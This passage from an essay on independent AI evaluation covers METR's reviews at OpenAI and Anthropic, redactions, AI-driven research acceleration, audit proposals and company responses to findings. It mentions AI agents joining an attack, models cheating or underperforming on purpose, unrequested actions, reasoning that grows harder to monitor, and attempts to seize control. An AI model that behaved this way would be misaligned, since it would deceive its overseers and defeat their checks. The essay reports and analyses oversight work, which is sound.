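OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of its scope and terms. For example, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't see the redacted material, but three people who saw it signed a judgment on whether it matters. This is more informative than California's rule, under which the developer gives the reason for a redaction.

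OpenAI also commented on drafts, which led the investigators to change some of the emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge knowing that a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. A redaction statement wouldn't reveal this kind of influence, because nobody removed anything. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

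### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

At Anthropic, METR checked the company's public claim about how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's risk reports discuss this effect because faster AI research could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. In August 2026, the public version of its report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

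METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

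Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and a reader of "not yet" would naturally assume a larger margin. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

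METR had disagreed with Anthropic on the subject before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

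| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Inside access to unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by Anthropic making one large jump and otherwise progressing at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

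METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. A company could then truthfully report either that its progress had doubled or that AI had not yet doubled it. Verifying a claim like Anthropic's therefore requires first establishing whether it refers to the total acceleration or only to the part due to AI.

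### What the public has to take on trust

The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is very different from the one about OpenAI. Anthropic let METR share METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

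METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which a reader would need to forecast the next year.

An outsider can collect benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models and calculate their rate of improvement, but has to trust METR and Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models. The outsider also has to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges had several plausible readings. METR's record of contradicting Anthropic is a reason to trust METR's account more than Anthropic's word alone, but it doesn't show that METR weighed the redacted evidence correctly.

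Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then read the full report, though most of the public still could not.

### Publish the evidence or audit the claims?

Six weeks before METR published its Anthropic assessment, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI argued that verification was the wrong place to start. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. OpenAI's statement that Sol's rates of unrequested action "remain low" has the same problem. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only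 show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work much as scientists do, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for ways to test them. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgment calls.

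Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set safety standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by choosing a lenient one.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators described their sampling, sweeps and errors but published neither their prompts nor their code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can.

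The Anthropic assessment is a harder case. The first benefit Cotra wants is for competitors to learn from the evidence, which is what Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent. Publishing records of agents misbehaving gives rivals limited help, but a detailed account of why research has become faster could show them how to speed up their own. Evidence transparency is therefore likely to work better for misbehavior than for the pace of research.

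In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits, Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety details private and only experts can interpret them. They propose that auditors see those details under secure conditions, then verify the company's claims and compare its practices with standards.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much they can rely on an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI was far below the highest level because the investigators depended on OpenAI to extract the data.

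Both sides agree that present claims are too vague. Cotra's order of work seems right for things nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether a model would try to seize control. But auditors can already check some claims, such as whether OpenAI tested the snapshot it released, whether staff reviewed an alert, or whether Anthropic's public estimate matches its private one. When evidence has to stay secret, an assurance level would also give readers a standard measure of how thoroughly the auditors had looked, which METR's redaction statement doesn't provide.

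### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | Change one condition and see whether the behavior changes |
| Reasoning traces | Look for the model's reasons, and for signs that it is cheating or holding back |
| Weights | Run any test, study the model's internal activity, or train it further to draw out hidden abilities |
| Training records | Trace where a behavior came from and which other models may share it |
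| Staff | Learn how a data set was made, which other records exist and what people noticed at the time |

These kinds of access have no simple order. At OpenAI, the investigators had reasoning traces and could question staff, but could not query the research model that led the attack. With queries, they could have given copies of the model solvable tasks and an imitation of the message board to see whether it would still join in, which can't be determined from the transcripts alone.

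Reasoning traces have already changed how METR evaluates models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. Scores from querying the model would not have revealed either. This method depends on models continuing to reason openly, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor.

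OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for that evaluation, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR had to take the answers on trust, but specific answers are still useful because a later investigator with access to training records can check them.

### Security and independence

Every additional person with access is another possible source of leaks, and a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges with it. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents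 as near misses.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting what each person knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A company can also keep the material on its own premises and computers, as OpenAI did, but this makes the investigators more dependent on the company. After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues had to wait until the next morning for OpenAI to send them the draft they had started writing.

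Anthropic has since gone further. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members, that Anthropic supplies their hardware and workspace, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The November assessment showed that a company without a veto can still remove most of the important evidence.

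Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fees, but it could not have done its analysis at OpenAI without OpenAI's computing power and OpenAI's consent to each visit. A public fund could pay for the computing. Only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from ending access after an unwelcome finding.

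Assessing several companies on the same terms may also help, because it makes it easier to notice a company that redacts much more than the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a redaction statement covering all four companies, which said that, except where noted, none had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

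### Do companies act on the findings?

Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that outside evaluations lead to changes. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, they collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

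For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company. They counted only particular measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

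The 86% may include problems that a company fixed without announcing it or already knew about, so it doesn't measure how many problems companies ignored. But a customer who reads about a dangerous failure in an outside evaluation usually can't find out whether the company has fixed it. The old finding is then a poor guide to the current model, even if it was correct when the evaluators published it.

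The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A company could start using such procedures without waiting for a law. For each significant finding, it could state whether it accepts the result, what it has changed and which snapshot first includes the change. The original evaluators could then run the same test on that snapshot.
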